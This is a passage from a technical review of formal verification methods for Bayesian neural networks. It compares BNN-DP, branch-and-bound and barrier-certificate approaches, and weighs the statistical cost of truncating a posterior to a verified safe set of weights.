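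In a larger network, the weighted sum that enters a unit is normal for any given z. Hundreds of weights reduce to one mean and one standard deviation, and the average of the ReLU of a normal variable has a closed formula:

μ·Φ(μ/σ) + σ·φ(μ/σ).

The functions V_k soon become too complicated to write down, so the program bounds each one above and below with piecewise linear functions. The pieces are regions of the possible values of a layer's units, whereas Wicker and colleagues divide the possible values of its weights. A layer of 512 units with a digit image as input has about 402,000 weights and biases, but the regions have only 512 dimensions, so it is easy to find one that holds nearly all the probability. The program can still give the values outside it a finite bound, because the normal tails shrink faster than a linear function grows.

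The computation needed to divide the regions more finely grows exponentially with the number of units. Adams and colleagues report that two regions per hidden layer were enough in almost all their experiments. They explain that only a few units are generally active and influence the result.

The BNN-DP paper compares its method with a 2021 method by Berrada and colleagues, which looks for the worst combination of weights within a posterior cut off at three or five standard deviations. The table shows the results for the cutoff at three standard deviations, averaged over 100 test points.

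| Task and network | Quantity | BNN-DP | 2021 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, 1 × 64 | Certified output range (smaller is better) | 0.044 | 0.3 |
| Robot arm, 2 × 256 | Certified output range | 0.968 | 2,716 |
| Robot arm, 3 × 256 | Certified output range | 69.5 | 21.9 million |
| Digits, 1 × 64 | Certified pixel change (larger is better) | 0.0150 | 0.0102 |
| Digits, 3 × 64 | Certified pixel change | 0.0032 | 0.0016 |
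| Clothing, one convolutional layer | Certified pixel change | 0.00065 | 0.00122 |

BNN-DP's large gains in the robot-arm task come from averaging over each layer, whereas the 2021 method allows all the weights to err in the worst direction together. BNN-DP's range for the deepest network, 69.5, is still too wide to be of much use. On convolutional networks, the 2021 method certified larger changes but took far longer, averaging 319 seconds on the images of clothing against BNN-DP's 3.7. Its guarantee also covers less of the posterior. Adams and colleagues calculate that, for a network with two hidden layers of 48 units, a cut at three standard deviations leaves only 0.1% of the posterior.

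BNN-DP bounds the averaged prediction, and those bounds don't carry over to P_safe. In the earlier example, two equally likely networks are each wrong on a different picture, so P_safe is zero. If there are two classes, and each network gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 on the picture it gets wrong and 0.99 on the other, the averaged probability of the correct class is 0.695 on both pictures, so the averaged prediction is right on both.

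The same recursion can still bound P_safe if h is 1 for acceptable outputs and 0 for all others. V_0(x) is then the probability that a drawn network's output at x is acceptable. P_safe can't exceed the lowest value of V_0 over T, so an upper bound on V_0 at any input in T is also an upper bound on P_safe. A lower bound on V_0 is a lower bound on P_safe only if T contains a single input, as in Batten and colleagues' test on colour photographs. With more inputs, the recursion doesn't track whether the same weights give acceptable outputs at all of them.

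### Dividing what is still undecided

Li and colleagues refine boxes of inputs with a form of branch and bound, in which a program splits a region whenever its bounds are inconclusive. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) also use branch and bound to study fixed networks with random inputs, in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*.

Boetius and colleagues combine bounds on several probabilities to prove statements about ratios. Suppose a network recommends job candidates, and a fairness rule requires its recommendation rate for a disadvantaged group to be at least 0.8 times the rate for everyone else. If the algorithm has bounded the first rate between 0.40 and 0.44 and the second between 0.46 and 0.50, the ratio is at least 0.40/0.50 = 0.8, so the algorithm can stop without computing either rate exactly.

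The algorithm is sound, and under mild conditions it is complete, meaning it always reaches an answer in finite time. Computing such a probability exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Boetius and colleagues point out that this doesn't settle which problems are solvable in practice. On a collision-avoidance benchmark, their program took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier one.

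P_safe is the same kind of probability, with random weights in place of random inputs. Boetius and colleagues leave this case aside because networks usually have vastly more parameters than inputs, so the distribution over weights has far more dimensions.

In the linear model with m = 3, the best safe box for 25 equally important weights has mass 0.0003, so proving a bound of one half takes at least 1,500 safe boxes. For 100 weights, it takes more than 10^20. These minimums apply to every collection of boxes, so a better rule for choosing the next split can't lower them.

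Splitting along other boundaries partly avoids this limit. Verifiers for fixed networks often split a region by whether a hidden ReLU is active, and *BaB-prob* does the same for random inputs. For random weights and one fixed input, the weights that make a first-layer unit active form a half-space, whose mass is a single normal probability. The program wouldn't have to split on units that are almost certainly active or almost certainly inactive.

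From the second layer on, each unit's input is a sum of products of weights from different layers, so the boundaries between active and inactive are curved. No formula gives the probability mass of a region with curved boundaries in thousands of dimensions, and estimating it by sampling would turn the sound bound into a statistical one. When the inputs range over a set T, there is also a third case, in which a unit is active for some inputs and inactive for others with the same weights. Branch and bound over weights is therefore realistic only when at most a few dozen weights account for nearly all the posterior's uncertainty.

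## What is gained by cutting the posterior down to a safe set?

A verified set of weights can do more than give a lower bound on P_safe. An engineer who controls how the system draws its weights can forbid every weight vector outside the set. If A is the verified set and q(A) is its mass, the new distribution is

q_A(w) = q(w) / q(A) for w in A, and 0 elsewhere.

Every vector in A is safe, so P_safe under this truncated posterior is exactly 1, however small q(A) is. In the two-weight example, the safe square [−1, 1]² has mass 0.466. A program that draws from the posterior and discards every vector outside the square needs 2.1 draws on average for each safe network it keeps.

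### The price

Total variation distance measures how far truncation moves the posterior. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Inside A, truncation multiplies the density by 1/q(A), which is at least 1, and outside A it sets the density to zero. The two distributions therefore differ most on the event "w lies outside A", which has probability 1 − q(A) before truncation and 0 after it. The distance is

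1 − q(A).

Truncating the posterior to a safe set discards the probability mass outside that set. For the square, the discarded mass is 0.534. Truncating to a verified set large enough to prove P_safe ≥ 0.95 discards at most 0.05. Truncating to a box of mass 10^−7 discards 0.9999999, so the new distribution excludes nearly every network that the trained posterior would produce.

The mass q(A) that the original posterior puts on the safe set A also limits how much of a guarantee carries back to that posterior. If a quantity between 0 and 1 has average a under the truncated posterior, its average under the original is at least q(A)·a. With a = 0.99, this lower bound is about 0.94 when q(A) = 0.95, but only about 10^−7 when q(A) = 10^−7.

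A distribution over a finite list of verified weight vectors is at distance 1, the largest possible, from the continuous posterior it replaces, because the list has probability 1 under the new distribution and 0 under the posterior.

### Controllers that must never fail

Lechner and colleagues truncate the posterior because they want a controller that stays safe forever. Their controllers redraw the weights at every step, so any remaining chance of an unsafe draw would recur.

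Their sets are boxes centred on the posterior mean. To show that a box is safe for unlimited time, they look for a positive invariant, a set of states with three properties:

- It contains every state in which the system can start.
- From any state in the set, any weight vector in the box leads to another state in the set.
- It contains no unsafe state.

By induction, the system never leaves the set. The second property holds for every weight vector in the box, so the controller can redraw its weights any number of times.

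A small neural network with fixed weights, the certificate network, defines the invariant set as the states where its output is at least 0. Lechner and colleagues first train it on sampled states, with starting states labelled as inside and unsafe states as outside. A solver for mixed-integer programs then searches for a violation of any of the three properties, using the exact encoding of weight boxes described earlier. If it finds a state in the set whose successor lies outside, the algorithm adds the pair to the training data. The training penalty for the pair is zero if the certificate network excludes the first state or includes the second. Training and search repeat until the solver proves that no violation exists or time runs out. The pseudocode returns "Unsafe" after a timeout, although a timeout doesn't show that the box is unsafe.

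To find a large box, they start with a narrow one and widen it, reusing the last successful certificate network each time. They tested three control tasks, all with piecewise linear dynamics so that the solver could handle them:

- an unstable linear system with two state variables, which the controller must keep near the origin;
- an inverted pendulum, which it must keep from falling;
- a collision avoidance task, in which it moves up or down to dodge an approaching intruder.

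Each controller had one hidden layer of 16 units. When only the last layer's weights were random, the largest certified box had a half-width of 2 standard deviations in all three tasks. When every weight was random, the half-width was 0.5 for the linear system and 1.5 for the other two. All six results used extra training states, which simulations had labelled by whether they led to an unsafe state, and the runs took between 40 seconds and 15 minutes. Without the extra states, the method certified no box for collision avoidance. Without retraining on counterexamples, it certified only one box across the three tasks, with a half-width of 0.2.

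Lechner and colleagues describe the final step as rejection sampling, in which the controller draws a weight vector and tries again if it falls outside the box. For a box of mass 3.6 × 10^−41, the mass later calculated for the linear system with all weights random, that would take about 10^40 attempts. But if the weights are independent, the loop is unnecessary, because truncating the product of their distributions to a box is the same as truncating each weight to its own interval. To sample each weight, a program can draw a uniform number between Φ((l − μ)/σ) and Φ((u − μ)/σ), where l and u are the ends of the interval, apply the inverse of Φ, multiply by σ and add μ. This takes one draw per weight, however small the box's mass.

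For a union of boxes, the program first picks a box with probability proportional to its mass and then samples a vector inside it. If the vector lies in k boxes, the program keeps it with probability 1/k and otherwise starts again, so that overlapping regions are not sampled too often.

### One certificate for many boxes

In *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Systems with Bayesian Neural Network Controllers* (2023), Zeng, Yang and colleagues certify many boxes instead of one. They work with continuous-time systems and split the proof into a part about the system and a part about the network.

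The method first fits a polynomial p(x) to the actions of the network whose weights equal the posterior mean. It then looks for the largest γ such that any controller whose action stays within γ of p(x) keeps the system safe. The proof is a barrier certificate, a function B of the state that is at least 0 at every starting state and negative at every unsafe one. Wherever B equals 0, it must be increasing along the system's motion for every action within γ of p(x), so B can't go from positive to negative. An optimisation program searches for B and γ together.

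The second part concerns only the network. Zeng and colleagues draw up to 5,000 weight vectors from the posterior, put a box around each, and check that every network in the box stays within γ of the polynomial p in every state. To do so, they divide the state space into cells. At the centre of each cell, they compute the largest deviation from p over the box, then add a bound on how much the deviation could grow between the centre and the cell's edge. This bound is a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the function changes, times the distance to the edge.

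All the boxes share one barrier certificate, so Zeng and colleagues can collect those that pass. With the method of Lechner and colleagues, two boxes could have different invariants, and a controller that switched between the boxes could leave both invariants. But the band around the polynomial excludes safe controllers that act differently.

Zeng and colleagues reran the three earlier tasks with the published networks. The table shows the mass of the 2021 box, of their single box around the mean, and of all their boxes together.

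| Task | Random weights | Half-width in 2021 | Mass in 2021 | Single box, 2023 | All boxes, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | Last layer | 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| Linear system | All | 0.5 | 3.6 × 10^−41 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| Pendulum | Last layer | 2 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Pendulum | All | 1.5 | 9.0 × 10^−7 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Collision avoidance | Last layer | 2 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
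| Collision avoidance | All | 1.5 | 7.0 × 10^−11 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

For the pendulum with all weights random, truncating the posterior to the 2021 box moves it by a distance of 0.9999991, while truncating it to all the 2023 boxes moves it by 0.18.

The very small masses fit the product formula for 97 and 163 random weights, but the networks that Lechner and colleagues describe have 65 and 115 weights and biases. The differences, 32 and 48, equal the numbers of first-layer weights, so the calculation may count those weights twice. With the smaller counts, the masses would be about 8 × 10^−28, 9 × 10^−5 and 7 × 10^−8, and the truncated posteriors would still differ almost entirely from the originals.

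Zeng and colleagues also tested six nonlinear systems, the largest of which models chemical oscillations in a slime mould and has seven state variables. For that system, a single box had mass 0.58 and all the boxes together had 0.95. The controller is still small, with 145 weights and biases. The running time depends on the number of state variables, because cutting each of the seven into ten intervals gives ten million cells. Zeng and colleagues identify this division of the state space as the main obstacle to efficiency.

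The figures for single boxes agree with the product formula, but those for all the boxes together need more caution. Zeng and colleagues say they remove overlaps by following the 2020 paper on P_safe, whose merging step is ambiguous and whose released code overstated the mass. The 0.95 is possible, because if boxes of half-width 2.9 around 5,000 draws all passed, their masses would add up to about 13 before any correction for overlap. If only the calculation of the mass were wrong, the controller would still be safe, but the penalty for restricting the posterior would be understated. If the program also merged boxes into larger ones and the controller sampled from those, it could draw unchecked weights.

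The formal guarantee also assumes that the weights change continuously over time, so it does not cover a controller that jumps to newly sampled weights. But the barrier argument seems to extend to such jumps, because the condition on B holds for every action in the band.

### Posteriors cut off at three standard deviations

Some verification methods need a truncated posterior before they can start. Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, bound the averaged prediction, and their bound requires every layer's output to stay in a finite range. If y is the last layer's output, c(y) is the quantity to average, and λ is any function of y, then for every input x

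average of c(y) ≤ max over y of [c(y) − λ(y)] + max over x of [average of λ(y) given x].

The first term takes the worst case, while the second averages over the weights. Berrada and colleagues use one such function for each layer and adjust them together to minimize the total. The best functions are the layer-by-layer averages that BNN-DP approximates, but on Bayesian networks they use linear functions for speed. If y could be any number and c(y) lay between 0 and 1, c(y) − λ(y) would have no upper limit for any non-constant linear λ, and the bound would be infinite.

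They therefore cut each weight's normal distribution off at three standard deviations. On six networks that classify digits, taken from the 2020 study of P_safe, the share of images they could certify rose from 39.4–79.6% with bound propagation alone to 42.4–87.4%. The extra optimisation added about 520 seconds to a run time of about 17 seconds. They say that these guarantees hold "with probability 1", which is true for the truncated posterior. But the smallest of the six networks has 101,770 weights and biases, so the cut keeps only about 10^−119 of its original posterior's mass, and the guarantee is formally vacuous for the original posterior. Berrada and colleagues list bounded support as a limitation of the method.

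Dropout posteriors don't need to be cut down to a safe set, because each weight takes only two values. On a dropout network with 11.8 million neurons, Berrada and colleagues certified a score of 29.5% for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones, while bound propagation alone gave 0%.

Truncation can also change averages in ways that are easy to miss. In an illustration, Berrada and colleagues restrict a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 to the interval from 0 to 1. They derive an upper bound of about 0.37 on the average of e^−X, using 1 as the mean of X. But the restriction lowers the mean to 0.54, and the true average of e^−X is e^−0.5, or about 0.61, so the bound is false. Their experiments on Bayesian networks avoid this error because they truncate each weight's distribution symmetrically about its mean, which leaves the mean unchanged.

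One could also clip the weights, moving any value outside the interval to the nearest end instead of drawing again. A weight clipped at three standard deviations has an atom of probability 0.00135 at each end. The total variation distance is again 1 − q(A), because clipping moves exactly the mass outside the box onto its boundary, where a continuous posterior has no mass.

### Does the change matter?

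Changing the distribution is legitimate for a controller, because it doesn't need to follow the trained posterior exactly and the engineer can choose to deploy the truncated version. A guaranteed safety probability of 1 is also much more useful than 0.95 for a controller. Zeng and colleagues cite an argument that autonomous driving needs a failure probability of around 10^−8 over a planning horizon.

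A claim about the posterior as trained is a different matter. The proof that every network in A is safe still shows only that the original P_safe is at least q(A). Truncation can also damage the uncertainty estimates, which are usually the reason for choosing a Bayesian network, because cutting off the tails narrows the spread of the sampled outputs. For fixed activations and independent normal weights, the last layer's output keeps this fraction of its standard deviation:

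| Cut at (standard deviations) | Spread that remains | Mass kept with 1,000 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28% | 10^−417 |
| 1.5 | 74% | 10^−62 |
| 2 | 88% | 6 × 10^−21 |
| 3 | 98.7% | 0.067 |

Total variation can overstate the practical effect of cutting the posterior. With a cut at three standard deviations and 1,000 weights, the total variation distance between the original and cut posteriors is 0.933, yet the output's spread falls by 1.3%. In the linear model with m = 3, the probability of an unsafe output would fall from 0.00135 to about 0.0012. Berrada and colleagues' certified predictions probably also hold for the original posteriors, but their method does not prove it.

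A cut at three standard deviations is often too wide to be safe. In the linear model with 10,000 weights and m = 3, a safe box centred on the mean has a half-width of at most 0.03 standard deviations. Truncating the posterior to this box leaves 1.7% of its spread, so the controller is almost the same as the single network at the posterior mean. An engineer who accepts that could drop the randomness and verify the mean network alone with ordinary tools.

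A program can also truncate the posterior without building a box, by drawing a weight vector, running a verifier on that one network, and keeping it only if the verifier proves it safe. The kept networks follow the posterior restricted to everything the verifier can prove safe, so truncation discards only the mass outside that set. In the two-weight example, an exact verifier would discard 0.052 of the posterior mass, compared with 0.534 for the box. Verified samples are therefore enough to filter a posterior, even though they give a vacuous bound on P_safe. Every draw requires a verifier run, which is too slow for a controller that redraws many times a second. Such a controller would also need every network to pass against the same invariant.

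### Safe sets for networks without a posterior

Lechner and colleagues sketched, but didn't test, a training method that moves the mean weights back into the verified box after each learning step. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025), a review, lists safe weight sets as one route to safe decisions, alongside methods that gradually expand a region of known safe choices.

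Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and Sosnin (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, apply a similar idea to updating ordinary networks. They compute as large a connected region of weights as they can in which every network meets a specification, then project each update onto it. The guarantee holds whatever data or training algorithm produced the update. In tests on sequential learning tasks and on fine-tuning large pre-trained models, their method prevented forgetting of earlier tasks as well as or better than heuristic methods. A network with fixed weights has no posterior, so truncation introduces no total variation distance here. Any loss in performance on the new task depends on whether the region contains weights that do well on it.
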